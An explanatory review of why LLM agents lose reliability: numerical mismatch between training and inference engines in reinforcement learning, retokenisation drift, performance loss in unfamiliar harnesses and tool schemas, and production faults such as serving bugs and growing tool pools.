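Training can collapse for many reasons, including badly chosen settings and flawed rewards. Zhong and colleagues isolated the effect of the mismatch by building VeXact, an inference engine that produces exactly the same probabilities as their training engine. VeXact uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, a standard inference engine.

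The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then got worse. Its reward on validation problems from a US maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. Only the engine differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. The 30B comparison used a single random seed, so the exact scores could differ on another run.

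Zhong and colleagues also tested GRPO, a widely used method that makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability before the updates. The training engine can recalculate that earlier probability, or the software can use the one the inference engine recorded during the rollout. Both choices failed in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recalculated probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and later dropped to nearly zero. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93, and training was also stable with two other random seeds.

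Recorded probabilities are correct for the rollouts, but the training engine still computes the updates with its own arithmetic. An update can therefore improve the policy in the training engine without improving the policy that generates text. To check this, the researchers recalculated the probabilities of earlier rollouts after each of the first ten updates on a set of school maths problems. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability had moved in the opposite direction from the one the reward implied. With VeXact, this happened for no tokens. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, and an update that helps one often hurts another. The 17.3% figure therefore needs confirmation in longer runs.

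In the same GRPO setting, the best combination of corrections kept the reward close to VeXact's. It truncated the weights of individual tokens and discarded whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Developers without an exact engine for comparison would have to find the right thresholds by trial and error.

The one report from a larger model is vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), which relays results from Fireworks, which trained GLM-5.2. The average gap was about 0.013 per token, twenty times the gap Ke and colleagues measured in their 1.5B model. GRPO-style clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much, discarded roughly 45% of tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with identical arithmetic in both engines discarded no tokens and stayed stable.

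### The FP16 remedy and the deployment gap

Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler solution: use FP16 for both training and inference, which usually takes a few lines of code. FP16's narrow range can turn very small gradients into zero, but training software already has a standard way to handle this. It multiplies the gradients by a large number, then divides by the same number before changing the weights. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

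The test used 1,460 maths problems, each of which a 1.5B model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. The table shows peak accuracy during training. Where there are two figures, they come from different training frameworks.

| Format | Correction | Peak accuracy | Result |
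|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | None (GRPO) | 73% and 84% | Collapsed early |
| BF16 | Truncated weight for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| BF16 | One weight per response, with the largest discarded | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | Plain importance sampling | 99% | Stable and fast |

In FP16 the choice of correction hardly mattered. Qi and colleagues found similar benefits in a 14B dense model and a 30B mixture-of-experts model. BF16 training also became stable when the inference engine ran in FP32, but inference then took nearly three times as long.

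They also argue that corrections leave a "deployment gap". Importance sampling adjusts the rollouts so that training finds the best weights for the training engine, but users receive answers from the inference engine, for which slightly different weights might be better. Even a perfect correction would therefore optimise the weights for the wrong engine, whereas FP16 reduces the difference between the two engines.

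The logic is sound, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Qi and colleagues cite the best corrected BF16 run, which scored 34% on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 39% for FP16. That run also learned slowly because its weights were noisy, so the five-point difference doesn't measure the deployment gap alone.

Another of their tests suggests that a finished model loses little when run at lower precision. They ran one model, without further training, in BF16, FP16 and FP32. It scored 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on the same competition, and 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% on an easier one. FP32, the most precise format, was best on neither. These differences are much smaller than those between the training runs, so most of the harm probably comes through training. The gap could still be larger in a model that has just been through unstable reinforcement learning. Shortly before a collapse, Qi and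 colleagues saw one engine give some tokens a probability near 1 while the other, using the same weights, gave them a probability near 0.

Developers may accept more mismatch to cut costs. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA report, found that generating rollouts in an 8-bit format was 10–20% faster for an 8B dense model and 30–50% faster for a 30B mixture-of-experts model. The dense model's accuracy fell noticeably without a correction, but was similar to its accuracy with BF16, a 16-bit format, when a correction called truncated importance sampling was used. In the mixture-of-experts model, the mismatch kept growing during training with both 8-bit and 16-bit rollouts, although accuracy held up with the correction.

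### Rounding error or optimisation problem?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that precision is the root of the problem. When they trained a 4B model, the mismatch grew along with the noise in the updates until accuracy collapsed at about step 300. The mismatch stayed low when they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 90%. A fixed rounding error would not change with the learning rate. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects.

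Their remedy is to start with the normal learning rate and halve it at regular intervals. Their warning sign is a sudden jump in response length, which can triple within a few steps, and they set the interval to about 1.8 times the number of steps before that jump. This schedule stabilised a 4B and an 8B model, including a run in which a common correction had failed. The factor of 1.8 is only a rule of thumb because it comes from those two models.

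*Beyond Precision* also tested FP16, and training collapsed much as it had in BF16. Yu and colleagues found that FP16 raised average scores by less than 0.3 percentage points on each of their three models. But their uncorrected runs had still ended with higher scores than the starting models, so there was no collapse for FP16 to prevent. The failure in *Beyond Precision* is harder to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results, and it shows at least that FP16 doesn't always prevent collapse.

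The rounding and optimisation explanations are compatible. Training stayed stable when Zhong and colleagues removed the mismatch without changing the learning rate, and also when Zhang, Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate without removing the mismatch. In these experiments, training seems to collapse only when the engines differ numerically and the updates are large enough to amplify that difference.

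Ke and colleagues found in October 2026 that the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. They ran each engine with and without fused operations. Training was stable when both engines fused operations or neither did, and collapsed when only one did.

They then changed the rounding in only one part of the training engine, the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text, to match the inference engine. This prevented collapse in all four models they tested, which share the Qwen architecture, and slowed the training computation by only 0.9–2.0%. Yet in the three models where they measured it, the average gap fell by just 3% to 22%. This part may matter so much because its rounding differences push updates consistently in a harmful direction while others largely cancel out, but the experiments don't establish why.

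### Errors between an agent's turns

Nearly all these experiments train a model to solve maths problems in a single response. Agents produce longer runs, and Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the error in the update grows at most with the square of a response's length. This is only an upper limit, so the actual effect on long agent runs remains to be measured. Large-scale agent training also usually generates rollouts while the weights are changing, so some come from an older version of the model. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that clipping, which works for old rollouts, doesn't work for numerical mismatch.

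Agent training has another problem, retokenisation drift. A harness normally exchanges text rather than tokens with the model, and resends the conversation at each turn. The software must split that text into tokens again, and the new split may differ from the original. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a model produces "having" as "h" and "aving", but the software later splits the word into "hav" and "ing". If the training engine uses the new split, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never chose.

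The text can also change between generation and training. A refund agent might write a tool call without a space after a colon, and the harness might add the space when it stores the call. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, adds that the template for the next turn may remove the model's earlier reasoning. The model is then updated on "a trajectory that never occurred". Importance sampling can't directly correct this, because it compares two probabilities for the same tokens.

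The usual remedy is to keep the original tokens. In the Miles system, the server stores the tokens and probabilities from each turn and reuses them, even though the harness works with text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that passes token numbers through the whole training process and converts only new messages, such as tool results, into tokens. *Polar* (2026) applies the same principle to existing harnesses and trains only on tokens the model generated. *T1* (2026), which covers long tasks in a computer terminal, also keeps re-split tokens out of the training data.

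Restoring the original tokens can introduce a new error. If the model received the re-split text at the next turn, restoring the original tokens changes the prompt it was responding to, according to *Agent Lightning v1.0*.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. They trained a 0.5B model on three-digit addition and deliberately split about one token in 25 into two. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as using a different batch of rollouts did. Token changes were much rarer without deliberate splitting. When they converted ordinary rollouts from four models to text and back, up to 5.2% of rollouts came back with different tokens, but no more than 0.08% of all tokens changed.

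They also tested whether splitting a tenth of the tokens during training on school maths problems affected final accuracy. The runs with the original tokens had higher final accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval included zero (−1.2 to 3.8). At the drift rates they found in practice, any effect on single-turn tasks is probably small.

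This problem may be worse for agents because their tool calls pass through more software. Dong and Qin rewrote nine example tool calls as a harness might, and the text changed in all nine. They constructed these examples, so the result doesn't show how often such changes happen in real training or how much they reduce reliability.

Deployers mostly buy finished models, but they can at least ask for batch-invariant serving, which would make answers to identical requests more repeatable. An unfamiliar harness can still change an agent's behaviour, even when the arithmetic in training and serving matches exactly.

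## What happens when an agent runs with tools or control software it was not trained with?

An agent often performs worse when its harness or tool schema differs from those in its training, a problem called harness mismatch. In the worst cases the harness can't parse the agent's tool calls, so the agent achieves almost nothing. More often the agent still works but loses part of what it gained from training. The clearest evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can retrain them and often know which harness their developers used.

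### How a model learns its harness

Post-training teaches a model the conventions of its harness along with the task. A model that imitates recorded coding runs learns how to make the repair, but also the name of the editing tool, the punctuation around its arguments and, if the harness required one, to write a plan. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because a call in the wrong format fails and makes the whole attempt less likely to succeed. Some developers also penalise such calls directly. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 10 points for completing a task and deducted 0.1 for each invalid action. If the harness never changes during training, the data doesn't show which habits the task requires and which only suit the harness.

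Coding harnesses differ in how they handle planning as well as in how they format tool calls. OpenHands, the open-source harness behind most public training runs, spreads planning throughout the work. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase before any edits. mini-swe-agent, which is about 100 lines of code, accepts only shell commands and has no planning phase. A model can also learn habits during training, such as how long to explore before acting and what to do after a failed step.

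Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, tested whether training leaves habits specific to one harness. They built six harnesses for web tasks simple enough that the researchers could calculate the best possible choices exactly. One harness allowed a single action per decision, while others let the model choose two clicks at once or added automatic checks, verification tools or extra instructions. They trained a copy of a 2B model in each harness, then ran every copy in all six. In each harness, the copy trained there came closest to the best possible choices.

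They then took one trained model and reversed the order of the fields in its input text, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. The information and the best action at every step stayed the same, but the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Showing the available actions as a list made almost no difference (86.0%), while reassigning the codes that stood for them cut success to between 57% and 68%. It would be hard to predict which of these changes would harm performance. The setup may exaggerate the effect, since a very small model chose each action from a menu with a single token. A larger model that reasons before it acts might be less affected.

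### Coding models in unfamiliar harnesses

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four open coding models in four harnesses. They built software to translate messages between the harness and the model, so they could change the model without modifying the harness. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub software issues with automatic tests for each repair. The table shows the percentage of issues each model fixed on its first attempt. The base models are the general-purpose models from which developers trained the coding models listed below them.

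| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B (base)* | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B (base)* | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands runs, while SERA and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines. SWE-Lego's score fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls, and most of its runs contained no readable action. Translating the calls into the format OpenCode expects could probably fix this. Nebius's score fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, with no such simple explanation. In Claude Code, requests to SERA and Nex-N1 failed because a fixed output limit conflicted with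 the amount of text the models could handle. The researchers fixed this by extending that amount, and the table shows the scores after the fix.

### Does training cause the drop?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that training creates the gap in scores between harnesses, because the base models' scores vary less. They are right if the gap is measured in percentage points. The gap between the best and worst harness is 21 points for Qwen3-32B and 28 to 44 points for the three models trained from it. It is 29 points for Nebius and 14 points for its base model.

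But a model that starts with a score of 29% has fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score when it moves to mini-swe-agent, a larger relative loss than SWE-Lego's 29%, SERA's 51% or Nex-N1's 69%. These models seem to do worse on mini-swe-agent whatever their training. Nebius fits the researchers' claim better, since it loses 59% of its score on the same move, compared with 44% for its base model.

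The trained models still beat their bases in 11 of the 12 cases outside OpenHands, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where its calls were unreadable. The skills these models learned do transfer to other harnesses, but by an amount that is hard to predict. Nebius beats its base by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so it loses most of its advantage in the last two. SWE-Lego's advantage is larger in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6), even though its training runs came from OpenHands.

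The drops from OpenHands may also be somewhat exaggerated. Thangarajah and colleagues used published OpenHands scores for all four trained models instead of rerunning the tests, and the original tests may have used more favourable settings.

The researchers suspect that much of the problem comes from planning habits. They ran another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in Claude Code. It fixed 42.8% of issues without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good plan helps, but this doesn't establish that planning habits cause harness mismatch. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before the repair began, so its plan may have helped mainly by giving the weaker model the bug's location.

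Thangarajah and colleagues next trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs, each with a plan followed by a repair. When the model was tested without a plan, its score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 52.8%, and it reached 54.6% in a newer version of Claude Code with updated tool schemas. The gains were smaller in harnesses it wasn't trained with, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent. With 500 issues, the standard error of a single score is about 2.2 points, so the OpenCode gain could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the harnesses also differ in call formats, turn handling and text limits, and that they didn't isolate the effect of planning from these differences.

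### Renamed tools in a simulated household

Kim and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They chose the training harness themselves and changed only the tools. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table, where an agent has 13 tools for moving around and handling objects. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 3,553 tasks and tested them on 274 others.

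The three harnesses differ in how much information they give the agent. The sparse one describes each tool in a single line. The middle one adds a list of the tools that work at the current step. The rich one also explains when each tool can be used and lists what the agent is carrying.

After training, they changed the tool schema in two ways. The milder change renamed every tool and argument. The stronger change also merged the 13 tools into five. The table shows the tool call an agent must make to move to a drawer under each schema.

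| Schema | Valid call |
|---|---|
| Original | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed and merged | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The prompt always described the current tools, so the agents had the information to write valid calls. The next table gives the 7B model's success rates in percent. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier, and GiGPO is a variant that also gives credit to individual steps. Each agent was tested in the same harness it had trained with.

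| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Renamed and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

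Renaming the tools did little harm on its own. When the tools were also merged, the GRPO agent with the sparse harness fell to 2.7%, below the 13.5% the same model scored without training.

The GiGPO agent with the sparse harness did better, but 81.2% of its calls were invalid. It wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, which match neither the old schema nor the new one. With the rich harness, only 4.3% of calls were invalid, but many valid calls still failed because the action was impossible at that moment, and the success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%.

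Kim and colleagues conclude that training with an informative harness makes agents more robust. But the agents trained with the rich harness also had its fuller instructions during the test, which could explain some of their advantage. A separate experiment with the original tools suggests that training matters too. When the GRPO agent trained with the sparse harness received the rich one afterwards, it scored 55.4%, no better than before and far below the 77.9% of the agent trained with the rich harness. For GiGPO the gap was much smaller, at 82.2% against 86.9%. More information also wasn't always better, since the GRPO agent with the middle harness beat the one with the rich harness by more than ten points after the tools were merged.

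These results come from small models in a simulated household. A similar pattern appeared in a simulated online shop, where a GiGPO agent with a sparse harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after the schema changed. A more serious limitation is that the list of usable tools comes from the simulator, which tracks what is possible at every step. A refund system could produce such a list from its order records and written policy, but an agent on the open web usually can't get one.

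### What the harness offers and what the model uses

A model's score in a new harness depends both on what the harness makes possible and on how well the model uses it. Mu and colleagues separate the two with the equation

J = C − M

Return is the reward for completing tasks minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which in the web experiments was the model before training. J is the return the agent achieves. The ceiling C is the best return any policy could achieve in that harness. The mismatch M is the return this model loses by choosing differently from the best policy.

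The mismatch can be written as

M = τ / (1 − γ) × average KL(π ‖ π*)

where π is the model's probability for each action and π* is the best policy's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The number τ sets the size of the penalty, and γ sets how much later steps count. The average covers the situations the model actually reaches, so a bad habit in a common situation costs more than one in a rare situation. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) turns the average loss per step into a loss over the whole run.

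In the experiment with reversed fields, the ceiling stayed at 0.438 because the best actions did not change. Mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484, so return fell from 0.423 to −0.046. Return can be negative because it includes the penalty.

The equation helps to predict when a model should switch harness. Further training in a fixed harness can reduce only the mismatch, while a new harness can change both the mismatch and the ceiling. Mu and colleagues studied nine switches that made a trained model worse at first but left room for improvement, then trained the model further in each new harness. All seven switches that raised the ceiling produced a better agent than the original, and the two that lowered it brought no gain. For eight of the nine, the researchers had recorded a prediction of whether the agent would improve, based on the ceiling and the expected remaining mismatch, and all eight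 predictions were correct. The size of the initial drop was a poor guide to the final result.

Nobody can calculate the best policy for real coding agents, so the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a substitute to estimate the ceiling and mismatch of five coding harnesses running Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 64.1% depending on the harness. Ranking the harnesses by estimated ceiling minus estimated mismatch gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the top two estimates were almost identical (0.297 and 0.296) and all the estimates came from three tasks.

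A developer that can retrain its model may reject a better harness if it tests that harness only with the existing model. A deployer that buys a finished model can't retrain it to fit a harness, so it should choose the harness in which that model works best today. Most deployers are in that position, according to the builder survey.

### Remedies that change the model

The most direct remedy is to train the agent with the harness it will use. In the household study, the 7B GRPO agent scored 22.5 points higher when it trained with the rich harness than when the harness was added after training. A model already trained with a different harness can recover some of the difference. Kim and colleagues took a 3B agent trained with the sparse harness and trained it further with the rich one, using a fifth of the original training budget. Its success rate rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1%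 for an agent trained with the rich harness from the start.

Developers who don't know which harness their customers will use can train with several. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares the success rates (in percent) of the two approaches on the ClawEval benchmark, using a 30B model.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
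| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training with ZeroClaw alone helped a little in the other two harnesses, and training with all three helped much more. But once the model had trained with all three, none of them was unfamiliar. The result therefore supports training with the harnesses that customers use, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a new one. Varied training doesn't guarantee good performance in a new harness, since Nex-N1 learned from runs in many formats and still did badly in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Developers still train models on runs from several harnesses. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of runs from outside harnesses to a coding model's training data, and reports that this variety helped in internal tests.

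Harness distillation instead trains the model to behave without an elaborate harness as it would with one. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested this on 28 behaviours, such as ways of using particular tools or memory, that a model showed only when the full harness prompted them. After distillation, the model showed them without that harness in 82.3% of the relevant cases. This figure measures behaviour, so a deployer can't use it to predict how many more tasks the agent will complete.

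After distillation, restoring the harness can also make a model perform worse. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), models distilled for legal and mathematical reasoning did as well or better without the harness. On a legal benchmark, one model had learned to compare possible criminal charges without help. The restored harness supplied similar cases that often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge, which interfered with the model's reasoning.

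Developers can also change the model and the harness together. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) does this for a 9B coding model. A stronger model reads the agent's recent runs, looks for recurring problems and proposes new tools or automatic messages. The system tries each proposal and keeps it only if it raises the success rate or the share of attempts useful for training, without lowering either. For example, when the agent began to run fewer tests during training despite reminders, the stronger model changed the tool that prepares a repair so that it ran the relevant tests automatically.

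The next table shows the percentage of issues fixed on three software benchmarks. The plain harness is mini-swe-agent. The "guided" models also received written advice on repair strategies during training, but not during the test.

| Training | Harness in test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, plain harness | Plain | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| GRPO, OpenHands | OpenHands | 51.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
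| Guided, plain harness | Plain | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Guided, plain harness | Evolved | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Guided, evolving harness | Plain | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Guided, evolving harness | Evolved | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

The full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.4 to 12.6 points. Without the evolved tools, the model scored 4.7 to 7.7 points lower, but it still did slightly better in the plain harness than the guided model that had trained there, so training with better tools didn't harm its performance without them. The evolved tools also improved the scores of the model that had trained without them by 2.0 to 5.3 points, so roughly half of the benefit came from the tools themselves and the rest from training with them.

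The model kept the benefit of the written advice after the advice was removed, but it still needed the tools, probably because a model can learn advice but can't reproduce everything a program does for it. A new model trained from the start with the finished harness came within one point of the full method on every benchmark, so the main value of evolving the model and harness together may be that it finds a good harness. These results come from one base model and one training run per method, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

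The gains from these remedies aren't directly comparable because each study used different models and tasks. Training with the deployment harness has the most direct evidence, but it ties the developer to a known harness. Training across several harnesses is more practical for a model with many customers.

### What a deployer can change

A deployer that can't train a model can still adapt the harness to it by keeping tool names and call formats close to those the model already uses, or by translating between formats. Some serving software can also force the model to produce only valid calls. That constraint would have prevented most of the malformed calls in the household study, but not valid calls made at the wrong moment.

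Small models can gain a great deal from a harness that suits them. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents one for models that run on a laptop. It checks whether the required files exist and keeps the agent from finishing if they don't. On the researchers' own tasks, a 2B model scored 0.821 out of 1 with Mingbird and 0.271 with the best of three other harnesses. Many of the failures with the other harnesses were tasks the model never attempted or soon abandoned. Because the researchers designed both the harness and these tasks, a separate experiment is more convincing. They turned off five of Mingbird's six completion checks on 18 tasks that weren't used to design it, and the average score fell by 0.152.

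### Do frontier models have the same problem?

Harnesses clearly affect the scores of stronger models, but how much of the effect comes from the models' training is much less clear. Outsiders can't retrain closed models and mostly don't know which harnesses their developers used in training. A better harness can also help a model for reasons unrelated to a mismatch with its training. In the household study, GPT-5 Mini had no training on the tasks, yet its success rate rose from 28.1% with the sparse harness to 68.3% with the rich one.

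The effects can be large enough to change which model looks best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness and finds that both the model rankings and the best harness for each model depend on the task. How well models ranked in their native harnesses, the ones their developers built for them, also varied by task. This suggests that familiarity with a harness is only one influence among several, because if it were the main one, a model should usually do best in its native harness. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it used one run per task and didn't fully match the settings, tools or budgets.

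*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. Wang and Huang cite Starace's comparison of five models in three harnesses, where the choice of harness changed a model's GAIA score by up to 28 points. For this reason, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every published agent score should come with a description of the harness. Without that description, a deployer using a public ranking to choose between two models could pick the worse one for its own system.

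Stronger models may depend less on the harness, but the evidence is mixed. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that a strong frontier model fixes more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified issues in mini-swe-agent, the harness in which their smaller models did badly. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.73), but this relationship disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). As models improve, they may depend less on the harness to get a task mostly right, but they still depend on it to get the task completely right.

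Improvements to a harness don't fully carry over between models either. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had recent frontier models rewrite harnesses to raise another model's score, then tested the finished harnesses with models not involved in the rewriting. On three of the benchmarks, every harness kept only part of its gain. A deployer that has tuned its harness to one model may therefore have to retune it when switching to another.

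## What can break an agent after it has gone live?

An agent can get worse in production even if its owner changes nothing, because it depends on software that other people control. The provider may replace the model or change its settings, and the servers running the model can develop faults. Other teams may add or alter tools. The platform that hosts the agent may restart it and erase the record of what it was doing. Tests before launch cover only the versions in use at the time.

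### Changes to the model

A deployer can usually choose when to move to a new model. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic says it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

Upgrading to a more capable model can break an agent. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* reported that their prompts, harnesses and evaluations had come to depend on one model's behaviour. Suppose the refund agent's old model often forgot to ask for consent, so the shop repeated that instruction three times in the prompt. A new model that follows instructions more literally might ask the customer three times. The shop's tests could also wrongly fail the new model for taking a different but equally good route to the right refund.

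Some teams therefore keep using an old model alongside a newer one. The study cites one example, an agent that recommends actions to the engineers who keep a company's software services running. The study doesn't report how many teams had this problem or how much performance they lost, so the interviews show only that it happens.

A provider can also change the software around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a month of complaints to three such changes. The changes affected the coding agent Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

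Two of the changes were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which it considered a worthwhile trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The other change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and several weeks of testing found no harm. After the release on 16 April, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. A drop of that size is easy to mistake for chance variation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

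### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that reached customers who used the models directly. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

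A fault that affects 0.8% of requests hardly changes the average success rate. If affected requests succeeded half as often as usual, an agent with an 80% success rate would fall to 79.7%. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall to 73.6%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

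Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month, about three weeks after the fault appeared. It deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on 17 September.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August, with different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

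One of these later faults occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. According to a notice Willison quotes, Opus 4.1's quality was degraded for 56.5 hours.

The other involved the kind of rounding problem that can also disrupt training. In December 2024, engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the fault to parts of the calculation that ran at different precisions. When they corrected the precision and removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a separate error in the step that finds the most probable tokens. This error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

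The third change behind the 2026 complaints was also a fault, this time in the harness. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once to save money. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent still had a record of its actions but not of the reasons for them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It shipped the bug on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff missed it partly because they were using different builds from the public.

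Providers catch many other faults automatically. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), one provider's study of 156 severe incidents, attributes about 60% of the incidents to inference engine failures and reports that monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents. A server that stops responding triggers an alarm, but Anthropic's faulty servers kept returning fluent text, which is much harder for a monitor to recognise as a failure.

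### New tools, skills and specialist agents

A change to a tool can break an agent directly. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists changed schemas and data types among the reasons a correct call can fail, though the taxonomy contains no measurements. Adding tools gives the agent more ways to choose badly, even if the old ones still work.

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving an agent more tools, skills and specialist agents to use. It took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks: EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers office work such as customer service and personnel records, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers tasks in many kinds of specialist software. The researchers released the tools in three to six stages, starting with those that the most tasks needed. They first ran each task at the earliest stage where all its tools were available,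 then ran it again after adding the rest. They did the same with skills, which are written procedures an agent can look up, and with specialist agents that a lead agent can call on. They kept the model and the tasks the same throughout.

The largest losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. The specialist figure comes from one system, the Codex harness with GPT-5, on Agents' Last Exam, as the pool of specialists grew from 2 to 24. It is a relative loss, so a fall in the success rate from 6% to 3.9% would count as 35%. With the growing pool, the system passed only 4.2% of the 63 tasks in that comparison, which is fewer than three, so the loss amounts to one or two tasks. The size of the loss is very uncertain, both because so few tasks are involved and because the paper's overview gives a different figure for specialists, 46.4%.

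Adding tools sometimes helped. An agent passed 30.2% of the office tasks with the full set of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required. But it used 2.8 times as many tokens with the full set, so adding tools can raise a deployer's bill even when it improves results.

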